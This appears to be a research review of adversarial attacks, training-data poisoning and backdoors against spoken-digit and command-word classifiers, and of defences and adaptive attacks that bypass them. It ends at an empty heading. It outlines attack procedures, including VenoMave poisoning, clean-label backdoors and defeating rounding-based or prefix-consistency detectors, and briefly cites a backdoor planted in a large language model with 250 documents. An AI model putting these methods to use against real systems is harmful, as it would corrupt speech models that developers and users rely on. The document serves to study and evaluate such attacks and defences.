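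The meaning of 0.95 therefore depends on how they stored the spectrograms. They mention an 80 dB setting, which suggests the values are in decibels. If so, the attack could raise the energy in each cell of the spectrogram by at most about 24%, a modest change. If they had rescaled the values to between 0 and 1, the attacker could replace almost any spectrogram with almost any other, and an accuracy of 0% would be unsurprising.

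Korenev and colleagues list five PGD steps of 0.1, which can move a value by at most 0.5 from where the attack starts. If they kept these settings throughout, raising the budget above 0.5 could make a difference only if the attack started from a random point, and they do not say whether it did. The 36% under C&W, which has no fixed limit on the size of the change, probably reflects an incomplete search. They stopped the attack after 200 iterations and noticed no real difference when they varied its settings.

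A spectrogram altered by an attack may not correspond to any sound. Neighbouring frames share samples, so their rows cannot change independently, and the spectrogram leaves out the phase, which describes how the waves at different frequencies line up in time. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports a test of this on a classifier of four command words, "up", "down", "left" and "right", which reached 99% accuracy on spectrograms. The researchers attacked the spectrograms with 200 steps of PGD, rebuilt a waveform from each with the Griffin-Lim method, which estimates the missing phase, and computed new spectrograms from the rebuilt sounds. The classifier misclassified all of them. Because the budget limited the total size of the change to the spectrogram, the result does not show how loud the perturbation was in the rebuilt sound.

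Redden and colleagues attacked a digit classifier without using gradients. They first added random white noise, at a level they did not state, to all 5,000 test recordings, and accuracy fell to 75%. They then picked one recording of each digit that the classifier identified with nearly full confidence, and added the other nine to each at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the added recording's amplitude. The classifier got 118 of the 450 mixtures wrong. It answered "seven" in 41 of those errors and "nine" in another 41. Adding "seven" to "six" changed the answer at 10%, while adding "eight" to "six" changed it only at 50%.

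The paper calls the attack nearly undetectable to the human ear, but reports no listening test. A second digit at half amplitude is only about 6 dB quieter than at full volume, so listeners would probably hear two people speaking. The 450 files come from only ten recordings. The 73% error rate for "six" is based on 45 mixtures made from one recording of one speaker, which is too little evidence to conclude that "six" is especially vulnerable.

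*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) has the most precise attack on the waveform itself. The researchers trained AudioNet, which takes raw samples, and ran six untargeted white-box attacks on 2,000 recordings using IBM's toolbox. Three of the attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD, had a budget of 0.00005. If the samples ran from −1 to 1, that is about 1.6 steps of 16-bit audio, or −86 dB relative to full scale. The paper is about detecting adversarial examples, and it reports what share of them a detector caught but not how often each attack on the digits succeeded, so it gives no robust accuracy for AudioNet.

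Pu and colleagues also use AudioNet, and cite the AudioMNIST paper for its design. They train it to recognise speakers in LibriSpeech, so their results are not about spoken digits.

### Attacks that see only scores

The best-known early attack on a small-vocabulary speech classifier targeted command words without using gradients. In *Did you hear that?* (2018), Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava attacked a keyword spotter that Google distributed with TensorFlow. The network classified mel-frequency cepstral coefficients and was about 90% accurate on Speech Commands. The three researchers assumed that the attacker could submit any recording and read the model's score for every label, but knew nothing about its weights or design.

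Their attack is a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by repeated selection and mixing. To turn a recording of "yes" into "no", it works as follows:

1. It makes a population of copies of the recording and adds random noise to some of the samples in each copy. The noise affects only the eight lowest of the 16 bits in a sample.
2. It submits every copy to the model and records the score for "no". If the model classifies the highest-scoring copy as "no", the attack has succeeded and stops.
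3. Otherwise it picks pairs of parents at random, with higher-scoring copies more likely to be picked. It mixes the samples of each pair to make a child.
4. With a very small probability, it adds new noise to samples in each child. The children replace the old population, and the process returns to step 2.

Changing the eight lowest bits alters a sample by at most 255 steps, or about −32 dB relative to a clip that peaks at 10,000. The search needs no derivatives because selection keeps whatever changes raise the score. It needs many queries, since the model must score every copy in every generation. The paper does not state the population size, which is left to the published code, so the 500-generation limit alone is not enough to calculate the number of queries.

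Alzantot and colleagues picked 500 clips at random, 50 for each of ten words, and tried to make the classifier label each clip as each of the other nine words. They counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within 500 generations. Of the 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded. The median attack took 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. They also reported 100% success for untargeted attacks, but gave few details.

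The sampling error on the 87% is small, but larger than the 1 point it would be if the 4,500 attempts were independent. If all nine attacks on a clip tended to succeed or fail together, the sample would effectively be 500 clips and the margin about 3 points. The paper defines the attack as a change to correctly classified audio, but does not say whether the researchers removed clips that the model had already misclassified. At 90% accuracy, about 50 of the 500 clips could have been misclassified before any attack.

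In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful adversarial clips without knowing the original or target word. They gave the original word for 89% of the clips, the target word for 0.6% and another label for 9.4%. If those other labels were spread evenly over the eight remaining words, each word got about 1.2%, so listeners were no more likely to hear the target than any other wrong word. This is good evidence that the attack did not work by making the target word audible.

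The test does not show that the noise was inaudible, and Alzantot and colleagues expected listeners to hear it as background noise. The test also included no unaltered clips for comparison. Some Speech Commands recordings are unclear even without added noise, so the noise may have caused all, some or none of the 10% of answers that differed from the original word.

Samizade, Tan and colleagues later reused this kind of gradient-free attack on a keyword spotter to build a public dataset for training detectors (*Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, 2019).

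### The claim that gradients could not be used

Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm partly because they believed gradient attacks did not directly apply to their model. They wrote that the layers computing the spectrogram and cepstral coefficients were not differentiable, and that there was no efficient way to compute a gradient through them. They suggested that a white-box attacker might perturb the coefficients and then try to turn them back into sound.

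This was a mistake about the mathematics. Cepstral coefficients add only one step to the front end described above, a cosine transform that multiplies the log-mel energies by a fixed matrix. If a software library lacks code for the derivative, an attacker can write it. Carlini and Wagner contradicted the claim the same year when they published a gradient attack on a full speech recogniser.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, later ran gradient attacks on the same network design, again with cepstral coefficients as its input. Their version classified ten command words with 89.2% accuracy. They limited the perturbation to 0.03 per sample and measured targeted success:

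| Attack | Targeted success rate | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.89% | 0.05 s |
| PGD | 96.03% | 1.36 s |
| C&W | 97.92% | 9.16 s |
| Trained generator | 97.77% | 0.05 s |

The FGSM result is barely above 10%, the rate at which a ten-word classifier answering at random would give the chosen word. One large step may produce many wrong answers, as Korenev and colleagues found on digits, but it gives the attacker little control over which ones. PGD, with the same budget and more steps, produced the chosen word almost every time.

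These success rates are higher than the 87% for the genetic algorithm, but the attacks had different limits on how much they could change each sample. If the samples run from −1 to 1, a limit of 0.03 is 983 steps of 16-bit audio, nearly four times the 255 that Alzantot and colleagues allowed. Gradient attacks work on this kind of model, but we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference in success rates is due to using gradients.

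The last row is the method Xie and colleagues proposed. They trained a second network, the generator, to take in a recording and output a perturbation for it. During training, they picked a target word at random, added the generator's output to the recording, and adjusted the generator to raise the classifier's score for that word while keeping the perturbation small. They limited the perturbation to 0.1 per sample at first, then to 0.05 and finally 0.03. The generator also learned a small table of numbers for each target word, so one generator could serve all ten words.

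Once trained, the generator needs one pass through the network for each recording. On command words, it was about 183 times faster than C&W and 27 times faster than PGD. Xie and colleagues also report a speedup of up to 214 times, for speaker recognition. These comparisons leave out the generator's 10,000 training steps, which require training recordings and gradients from the model. The generator therefore saves time only if an attacker plans to alter many recordings.

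### One perturbation for many recordings

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every recording. A universal perturbation is a single signal v that changes the model's answer on most recordings. An attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to speech without knowing what the speaker will say.

*Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification* (Vadillo and Santana, 2019) gave early evidence that universal adversarial perturbations exist for command words. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of finding them.

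The first is a greedy method from image research. The attacker starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training recordings. Whenever adding v to a recording doesn't change the model's answer, they compute the smallest extra perturbation that would, add it to v, and reduce v if it exceeds the size limit. They stop when v changes the answer on 90% of the training recordings or after 100 passes through the set. Each addition can undo earlier progress because it is computed from only one recording.

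The second, which Abdoli and colleagues call the penalty method, improves v using a batch of recordings at once. It minimises the loudness of v plus c times a C&W-style penalty for every recording that the classifier does not yet label as the attacker wants. It keeps the altered samples within the valid range by expressing them through the tanh function, whose output always stays within a fixed interval.

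They tested both methods on the winning model of a public Speech Commands competition, which classifies raw audio into 32 labels. They computed v from 3,000 training recordings and tested it on all 158,537 test recordings.

| Method | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Signal-to-noise ratio | Relative loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 85.5% | 83.4% | 27.4 and 28.5 dB | −18.9 and −18.4 dB |
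| Penalty | 85.0% | 87.5% | 26.7 and 26.7 dB | −24.6 and −21.5 dB |

In the last two columns, the first value is for the targeted attack and the second for the untargeted one. The two methods were about equally successful, although the penalty method's perturbations had lower peaks. Abdoli and colleagues submitted the model's answers to the competition's scoring system, which measured an accuracy of about 19% under both methods. Guessing among 32 labels would be right only about 3% of the time, although they describe the model's accuracy as close to random guessing.

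The untargeted success rates count any change of answer as a success. With the penalty method, the answer stayed the same on 12.5% of recordings, but accuracy was 19%. If both figures cover the same recordings, some of the changed answers must have been scored as correct.

Xie and colleagues built a universal attack from their generator. They replaced its input recording with a trained signal, so that the perturbation it produced for each target word would work on any recording. With the limit of 0.03, these perturbations changed the classifier's answer on 90.03% of recordings and produced the target word on 89.90%, so almost every changed answer was the target word. Xie and colleagues report that Vadillo and Santana's method changed 52.78% of answers, but they do not state that its perturbation had the same size limit, so different limits may explain part of the gap.

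Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the tendency of untargeted universal perturbations to send most recordings to the same few labels, even though the attacker chose none of them. On a small vocabulary, this looks almost like a targeted attack. An untargeted success rate may therefore hide very uneven errors, with one or two words accounting for most of the wrong answers.

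People may notice these signals. Abdoli and colleagues, citing earlier work, considered a relative loudness between −15 and −45 dB tolerable. A perturbation at −18 dB has a peak about one eighth as high as the recording's, and it continues through the pauses, where no speech masks it. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) argued that researchers had put much more effort into developing new attacks than into testing whether people notice the perturbations.

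The researchers' listening study had 36 participants, according to SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a news summary on a security research site. The demonstration page *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, which includes audio examples, explains that earlier work treated perturbations below −32 dB as acceptable, but that listeners can easily detect them even at low levels. One example has a level of −32 dB on the usual measure and −8 dB on the measure the researchers proposed instead. In the University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai*, Vadillo says that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

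### Filters instead of added noise

All these attacks add a signal to the recording. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that instead makes some frequencies stronger and others weaker, as a different microphone or room might. They tested it on datasets of musical notes and environmental sounds, and on all 35 words of Speech Commands. Those words include the ten digits, but the paper doesn't report separate results for them.

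The filter h has one number for each mel band, and the attack multiplies the band by that number throughout the recording. It starts with every number at 1, which changes nothing. Each step then updates band i by

hᵢ ← clip(hᵢ + α·sign(Σⱼ ∂L/∂xᵢⱼ))

where L is the loss, xᵢⱼ is the current spectrogram value in band i and frame j, and the clip function keeps hᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.5, the attack can halve a band or make it one and a half times as strong. The two networks they tested used 128 and 64 bands, so the attacker controls at most 128 numbers. A waveform attack on a one-second clip at 16,000 samples a second controls 16,000.

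Dettmer and colleagues trained each network five times per dataset and compared their attack with a random search over filters of the same strength. On Speech Commands, the gradient-based attack lowered accuracy significantly more than random search for both networks. Accuracy fell noticeably even for small values of ε, which suggests that ordinary differences in equipment might also cause errors. However, the attack searches for the worst filter, and few microphones or rooms will match the one it finds.

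The attack also fails to find filters that would do more damage. With ε = 1, it could set every band to zero and erase the word, but Dettmer and colleagues found that neither search did this reliably. The measured accuracy is therefore too high at that setting, and perhaps at others. The update rule may partly explain the failure. By the chain rule, the derivative for hᵢ should multiply each frame's term by the original spectrogram value in that frame. The published formula omits this factor, giving quiet and loud frames equal weight, which can reverse the sign of a step when their terms have opposite signs.

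Dettmer and colleagues provide sound examples and say that weak filters are hard to notice because the timing of the sound stays the same. They did not run a listening test, but suggest one modelled on Vadillo and Santana's study as future work.

### From success rates to real attacks

A single adversarial example disproves a claim that a model is robust on that recording at that perturbation budget. The experiments on digits and command words show more broadly that undefended classifiers can fail on most recordings when the attacker has their weights or, in some cases, only their output scores. This holds for networks that take raw audio and for those that take spectrograms or cepstral coefficients.

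The success rates assume this access, which a real attacker may not have. Alzantot and colleagues needed the score for every label, but a phone that listens for a command may reveal only whether it heard one. They also passed the altered file straight to the model and left playback through a loudspeaker for later work. Xie and colleagues point out that most attacks need the complete recording to compute a perturbation, and by then a live speaker has finished the word. A universal perturbation removes that requirement, but the attacker still has to add it to the sound the model receives.

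An attack's success rate in practice is its success rate in experiments multiplied by the chance that an attacker meets all these conditions. If an attack works on 96% of recordings but the attacker gets the necessary access in only one case out of a hundred, it would succeed in about 1% of cases. None of these experiments measured that chance, which depends on the product and on how much effort the attacker is willing to make.

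## Experiments that tamper with the training data

An attacker who cannot alter the recordings a model receives may still be able to alter its training data. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2022) describes one way to do this, in which a malicious participant uploads altered clips to a crowdsourced dataset. Developers often crowdsource their data, as Warden did for Speech Commands.

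These attacks have two aims. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one recording, such as a particular person saying "eight", and alters training clips so that the finished model labels it "nine". The chosen recording stays unaltered, so a check of the model's inputs would find nothing wrong with it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger is present, such as a bird call or a certain tone of voice. Many papers use "poisoning" for both.

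Success rates are also calculated differently for the two attacks. A backdoor's success rate is the share of test recordings with the trigger that get the chosen label, so one trained model can supply thousands of results. In targeted poisoning, each trained model supplies one result, which is whether it misclassifies the chosen recording. Both kinds of attacker want accuracy on ordinary recordings to stay high, because a developer would notice a large drop.

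Every experiment that alters the training data requires at least one full training run, which is the main reason researchers use small vocabularies. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) notes that a command-word classifier can have thousands of parameters, while modern full speech recognisers have millions and may need thousands of hours of speech for training.

### Poisoning a digit recogniser

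*VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) attacks a system trained on the adult speakers in TIDIGITS. The system transcribes strings of digits using a fixed vocabulary of eleven words. A small neural network assigns each frame of sound to one of 95 states, each representing part of a word. A hidden Markov model then finds the most likely words for that sequence of states. To turn "eight" into "nine", the attacker has to change the states assigned to several frames in a row.

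The attack has three steps:

1. It works out which states "nine" usually produces in the training data and assigns one to each frame of the chosen recording.
2. For each of those frames, it selects training frames that already have the desired "nine" state. It selects more of them if the original "eight" state is common, because the altered frames must compete with genuine examples of "eight".
3. It alters the selected frames until the network's internal features for them surround the features of the chosen frame.

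The third step works because the network's last layer is linear. Let d(φ) = w·φ + b be the lead of the desired state over a rival state, where φ is a frame's feature vector. If the network learns to classify all P altered frames as "nine", d is positive for each of them, and

d((φ₁ + … + φ_P)/P) = (d(φ₁) + … + d(φ_P))/P > 0

A frame whose features match the average of the altered frames' features therefore gets the "nine" state too. But the attacker doesn't know which features the victim's network will learn, so Aghakhani and colleagues trained several substitute networks from scratch, adjusted the altered frames to suit all of them, retrained the networks on the new data, and repeated the process.

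With eight substitute networks, an attack took an average of 6.8 rounds and 3.3 hours. One attack therefore required training about 55 networks, and the 30 attacks in the experiment required more than 1,600. Each network had only about 100,000 parameters, while the smallest version of Whisper, a widely used full speech recogniser, has 39 million.

The attack succeeded on 26 of 30 recordings, or 86.7%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 70% to 95%, because there were so few attempts. Word accuracy on ordinary test recordings fell from 98.8% to 97.8%.

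Aghakhani and colleagues report that they poisoned 0.17% of the training data, measured by duration. The altered frames added up to 25 seconds out of about four and a quarter hours. They came from 388 of the 8,623 files, so an attacker would need to control about 4.5% of the recordings.

The procedure trains a test model after every round and stops as soon as that model makes the intended mistake, which could inflate the success rate. But when the researchers trained networks with other designs and training settings on the same altered data, the attack worked 80% to 87% of the time. The success rate fell to between 33% and 73% when they simulated playing the chosen recording in a room.

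The perturbation lasted less than a tenth of a second per file on average, but it had roughly 60% of the energy of the speech in the frames it altered. In a listening test, 23 people wrote down the original digits for 87% of the altered clips. A limit based on auditory masking cut the attack's success rate to 43% without making the clips easier to transcribe.

### The same attack on 35 words

Aghakhani and colleagues then attacked a system trained on all 35 words of Speech Commands, and concluded that the method scales to a larger vocabulary. They report an 80% success rate, but their table of individual results marks only 11 of the 15 attacks (73%) as successful. The 95% interval for 11 out of 15 is about 48% to 89%, so 15 attacks are too few to tell whether the larger vocabulary made the attack harder.

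The attack needed more altered data, about 117 seconds spread over an average of 1,400 clips each time, but this was a similar share of the training data, at 0.14%. Each recording contains a single command word, so the result does not show that the attack works on full speech.

### Noise in the AudioMNIST data

Korenev and colleagues report a much cruder experiment on AudioMNIST digits. They added random noise to the recordings and put the noisy versions into both the training and the test data, and accuracy fell from 99% to 17%. This was an attempt to damage the model in general, since they did not target a particular recording or use a trigger.

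The result is weak evidence about the effect of poisoning because the test recordings had changed as well. Noise in the test data can lower accuracy by itself, and the paper does not report the noise level or the share of training clips that contained it. Korenev and colleagues examined a single recording, of the word "one". They could not hear the noise in it, and other speech recognition systems still recognised the word. To isolate the effect of the training data, they would have needed to test the same retrained model on clean recordings.

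### Backdoors in digit and command-word classifiers

Three recent backdoor studies report high success rates with a few hundred to about 1,350 altered clips. The same four researchers co-wrote all three, so the studies do not independently confirm each other.

In *SPBA*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used the speaker's voice or emotion as the trigger. They transcribed command-word clips and used a speech generation model to produce the same words in, for example, an angry voice. They then changed the labels of the generated clips to the target word. A model trained on these clips should give the target word whenever the speaker sounds angry.

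*Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a subtler change of voice. It replaced only a short stretch of a command word with the same sounds in another person's voice, and also changed the labels.

An attack that changes labels can be exposed by anyone who listens to the data. The paid workers who checked the Speech Commands clips would have caught most recordings of "stop" labeled "yes", but their checks would not help a developer who downloads a copy altered later.

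In *DRL-CLBA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that keeps every label correct. A neural network first hides a trigger sound in recordings of one word, such as "no". The attack then slightly alters training clips of the target word, such as "yes", until a classifier's internal features for them resemble those of "no" with the trigger. The altered clips still contain the word "yes", so their labels are correct, but a model trained on them tends to classify "no" with the trigger as "yes".

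| Attack | Source | Task | Altered training clips | Success rate | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPBA, five triggers | Yao and colleagues | command words | 400–500 | 99.6–99.95% | 0.5–0.8 points |
| Pmeta-TLA, three triggers | Huang and colleagues | ten command words | 900–1,350 | 98.2–99.7% | not reported |
| DRL-CLBA | Huang and colleagues | ten digits (AudioMNIST) | 0.8% | 86.8–93.2% | at most 0.7 points |

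The ranges cover four networks in each study. The 0.8% for DRL-CLBA could be a share of all recordings or only of the target word's recordings, because the paper describes it as the rate for selecting clips of the target word. In a dataset the size of AudioMNIST, that would be 240 clips under the first reading and 24 under the second.

The attackers in the first two rows also control how the model learns. Both studies use special training methods that balance the ordinary task against the backdoors, so the results apply to an attacker who trains a model and then passes it on. With ordinary training, SPBA needed 1,000 to 1,250 altered clips for five triggers, and its success rate fell to between 96% and 98%.

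A backdoor that barely lowers clean accuracy can still be triggered by accident in normal use. Yao and colleagues note that most clips in their data are neutral speech. Clean accuracy therefore hardly tests whether an ordinary user who sounds angry would trigger the backdoor.

Yao and colleagues argue that multiple triggers make a backdoor harder to remove, but they did not test any defence. The other two studies tried several:

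- Fine-tuning continues the training on clean recordings. After 40 passes through the data, DRL-CLBA still succeeded on about 60% of digit recordings with one network and more than 65% with another. Pmeta-TLA stayed above 45%.
- Pruning removes units that are inactive on clean recordings. In both studies, it reduced the attack's success only by damaging clean accuracy about as much.
- STRIP mixes a suspicious recording with others and checks whether the answer stays unusually stable, as it might if a trigger controls it. It could not reliably separate recordings with and without a trigger in either study.
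- Filtering out high or low frequencies and adding background chatter left Pmeta-TLA's success at 95% or higher.

The DRL-CLBA paper also claims resistance to spectral signatures, a method for finding clips with unusual internal features, but gives no results for that test. The Pmeta-TLA study ran the test on 100 clips and found slightly higher anomaly scores for the altered ones.

### One label or a whole sentence

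The trigger only has to make a ten-label classifier score one label above nine others. The number of labels seems to matter little within small vocabularies. DRL-CLBA's average success rate was 90% on the ten digits, 88% on a set of 20 words and 88% on the 35 words of Speech Commands, although these datasets differ in more than vocabulary.

A full speech recogniser produces a whole transcript, which gives attackers new options. Bartolini and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a keyword spotter to output "move forward and stop" has to poison "forward" and "stop" separately, but can link the entire phrase to one trigger in Whisper. They tested this on the smallest version of Whisper by adding environmental sounds to recordings and a target phrase to the transcripts. The model fine-tuned on this data was highly vulnerable under several test conditions. A tool that removes non-speech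 sounds reduced the problem, but the results depended on the trigger and the conditions.

Repeated phrases are easier to detect than repeated labels. In a balanced digit dataset, a tenth of all clips have the label "seven", so a few hundred more may go unnoticed, but hundreds of different recordings with the same long transcript would stand out in a simple count.

In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) added about 0.4 seconds of quiet noise over one randomly chosen word in each altered recording and replaced that word in the transcript with a target word. The trained recogniser then writes the target word wherever the noise occurs, so an attacker could change "denied" to "allowed" and leave the rest of the sentence intact. The attack succeeded 89.3% of the time on average across four recognisers and two languages, English and Lithuanian.

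This is good evidence that backdoors can also work in models with larger vocabularies. It also shows that an attacker can target a sentence almost as easily as a single label by attacking one word at a time.

Defences adapted from image classification cut GhostWord's average success to 29.1%, but they also raised the word error rate on clean speech from 21.5% to 45.0%. Nafez and colleagues argue that large vocabularies make this trade-off worse, because suppressing the target word spreads the model's confidence over many competing words. The digit studies cannot confirm this explanation because they used different attacks and mostly different defences.

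### Small datasets and web-scale data

We cannot predict how much of a very large dataset an attacker would need to poison from the share that works on a small one. Whisper's developers trained it on more than half a million hours of speech. An attacker would have to alter at least 850 of those hours if the 0.17% share from the TIDIGITS experiment carried over, but only 25 seconds if the absolute amount did.

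Evidence from text models suggests that an attacker needs a fixed number of malicious examples rather than a fixed share of the training data. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. The backdoor made the model produce nonsense when a trigger appeared. This is easier than making a model produce a chosen wrong word, and the result may not apply to speech.

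Aghakhani and colleagues made one small comparison on TIDIGITS that bears on this question. They prepared altered clips using half of the training speakers. They added these clips first to the other half's recordings and then to the full training set, which contains about twice as much clean speech and so roughly halves the poisoned share. The attack succeeded on 26 of 30 recordings in the first case and 24 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Doubling a few hours of speech also leaves the training set far smaller than a web-scale corpus.

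Developers often fine-tune a large pre-trained recogniser on a small dataset of their own. An attacker can target that dataset and may not need to poison a web-scale corpus. In the Whisper experiment by Bartolini and colleagues, the training set had only 1,700 samples before poisoning, fewer than the number of digit recordings in most of the experiments above.

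## Experiments that test defences

Researchers have tried to protect digit and command-word classifiers by processing the recording before classification, training a second network to spot attacks, training the classifier itself on adversarial examples, and trying to recover the right answer after an attack. The results depend heavily on what the attacker in the experiment knew. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Testing a defence with adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier measures protection against attackers who don't know that the defence exists.

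### Compression and filtering

MP3 and similar formats save space by discarding parts of a sound that listeners barely notice. Adversarial noise is also hard to notice, so compression might discard it too. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tested this on ten command words, using compression to detect attacks rather than to restore the right answer. The keyword spotter classified each recording before and after processing, and they flagged the recording as adversarial if the two answers differed. A little compression should not change the model's answer for an ordinary "yes", but an altered "yes" that the model classifies as "no" often lies close to the border between the two labels, so a small change can switch the answer back to "yes".

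They made 1,800 adversarial examples with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues and mixed them with 1,800 unaltered clips. In the table, precision is the share of flagged clips that were adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial clips that the method flagged.

| Processing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 93.7% | 70.7% |
| AAC, a successor to MP3 | 95.0% | 81.2% |
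| Opus, used for internet calls | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Speex, an older format for calls | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% |
| Stereo panning and 1% lengthening | 95.8% | 82.4% |
| At least two of these six | 93.5% | 91.2% |

The precision figures apply only when half of all recordings are adversarial. The two-vote rule's precision of 93.5% means that it wrongly flags about 6.3% of unaltered clips. If a system received 100,000 recordings and 100 of them were attacks, the rule would flag 91 attacks and about 6,300 unaltered recordings. Some of these false alarms would do little harm, because the keyword spotter correctly classified only 40.4% of the unaltered clips that the rule flagged, compared with 92.7% of the rest.

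The attack in this experiment was not designed to evade the defence. Rajaratnam and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might get past it. They found that in the adversarial examples the rule missed, the added noise lay at lower frequencies, closer to those of speech. An attacker might therefore evade the rule by keeping the noise at those frequencies.

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, used filtering to make attacks fail rather than to detect them. They worked with a small recogniser that transcribes strings of digits from TIDIGITS. One filter removes frequencies above about 7 kHz. The other, slow feature analysis, takes each pair of neighbouring samples, along with their squares and their product, and keeps the weighted sum of these five numbers that changes most slowly over time.

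Word error rate was measured against the digits the attacker wanted, so a high rate means that the attack failed. It was 10.5% without a defence, 44.3% with the low-pass filter and 94.1% with both filters. On clean speech, the error rate against the true digits was 0.79% without a defence, 0.80% with the low-pass filter and 2.21% with both.

Pizarro and colleagues trained each network on filtered sound. In a control experiment, they left the filters out at test time, and the attacker's error rate against the network trained with both filters was 10.0%, about the same as with no defence. Training on filtered sound had therefore not made the network itself more robust. All the protection came from filtering the sound at test time, a step that the attack ignored. They left adaptive attacks to future work.

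### A separate detector

Samizade and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish adversarial recordings from normal ones. It has three convolutional layers and takes as input a table of 40 cepstral coefficients per frame. They tested it on two sets of recordings. One has 1,800 normal clips and 1,800 clips of ten command words attacked with the genetic algorithm. The other has 900 normal sentences and 900 attacked ones, made with a gradient attack on DeepSpeech, a full speech recogniser. Both sets and the detector's code can be downloaded from Aalborg University's *Audio adversarial examples*.

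| Training data | Accuracy on command words | Accuracy on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Command words | 98.4% | 48.8% |
| Sentences | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Both | 96.4% | 95.5% |

A detector trained on attacked command words did no better than chance on attacked sentences. Samizade and colleagues conclude that the two attacks leave different traces and that a detector needs training on each. This is plausible, but the command words last about a second, while the sentences last up to seven seconds and come from a different collection. A detector trained only on one-second clips might fail on longer recordings whatever the attack. Running both attacks on the same command words would test whether the change of attack alone causes the failure.

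Samizade and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. One would be easy to design, because the detector is a network with a gradient. The attacker would add a term for the detector to the quantity being minimised, and so search for a perturbation that fools both networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used attacks of this kind to defeat all ten of the published image detectors they tested.

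### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence can also make attacks fail in an experiment without making the classifier more robust. Rajaratnam and colleagues describe an earlier defence by Yang and colleagues that rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256. A command-word classifier with this defence gave the original answer on 63.8% of the genetic algorithm's adversarial examples. The derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack on the whole system would compute a gradient of zero for every sample. PGD would then leave the recording unchanged, and the measured robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy.

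Adversarial examples would still exist, however. A sample of 1,100 rounds to 1,024, while 1,160 rounds to 1,280, so rounding turns a change of 60 into a change of 256. Rounding also hides the direction in which the attacker should move, an effect called gradient masking.

An adaptive attacker can get around a rounding defence by applying the rounding when computing the classifier's answer but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is inexact but usually points in a useful direction. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) describe both techniques in *WaveGuard* and note that many defences that looked good had been tested only against attackers who didn't know about them.

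A detector for full speech recognisers by Yang and colleagues (2019) shows how a defence can look strong until the attacker accounts for it. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording, say the first half, and compares it with the start of the full transcript. If someone says "it was the pure language of the world", the first half might give "it was the pure", which matches the start of the full transcript. If an attacker has altered the recording so that the recogniser outputs "switch off wifi connection", the first half may no longer give "switch off", because the attacker computed the perturbation for the whole recording. A mismatch therefore suggests an attack.

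Yang and colleagues tested attackers who knew something about the detector, including some who guessed how much of the recording it would use. But Tramèr and colleagues found these tests incomplete. Their attack searched for a perturbation that produced the right part of the target sentence for several lengths of the recording at once. According to Hussain and colleagues, it fooled the detector every time with very little extra noise. The detector could not be tested on single digits, because half of "seven" has no correct transcript.

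Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested filters on spoken digits in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. They call the task speech command recognition, but their main experiments use only the digits from Speech Commands. They attacked two kinds of smoothing, downsampling, a low-pass filter and a band-pass filter, using PGD that accounted for each defence. The perturbation budget was 0.002, which is about 66 quantization levels of 16-bit audio if the samples run from −1 to 1. After 100 PGD iterations, robust accuracy was 1% with each defence, the same as with none.

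Attacking these filters did not require a clever method, because smoothing and filtering are simple operations on the samples and the gradient passes through them as it passes through the front end. A low-pass filter at 7 kHz also leaves the attacker most of the frequency range, since audio sampled at 16 kHz only contains frequencies up to 8 kHz. Wu's filters differ from those of Pizarro and colleagues, so the 1% figure does not directly refute the earlier result, but it is a good reason to doubt it.

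MP3 compression has had a similar test on AudioMNIST, in a master's thesis from Turin. Serafino, in *Adversarial Machine Learning applied to Automatic Speech Recognition systems*, attacked 1,000 recordings and reported the following accuracies for a network that takes raw audio:

| Recordings | Without MP3 | With MP3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 87% |
| PGD that ignores MP3 | 18% | 26% |
| PGD that accounts for MP3 | not applicable | 20% |

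MP3 never looked like a strong defence here, so the adaptive attack had little protection to overcome. The attack was also weak, because its 40 steps of 0.0000125 can move a sample by at most 0.0005. The code printed in the thesis for the first attack allows 0.005, ten times as much. With that limit, the adaptive attack might have pushed accuracy well below 20%.

### Adversarial training

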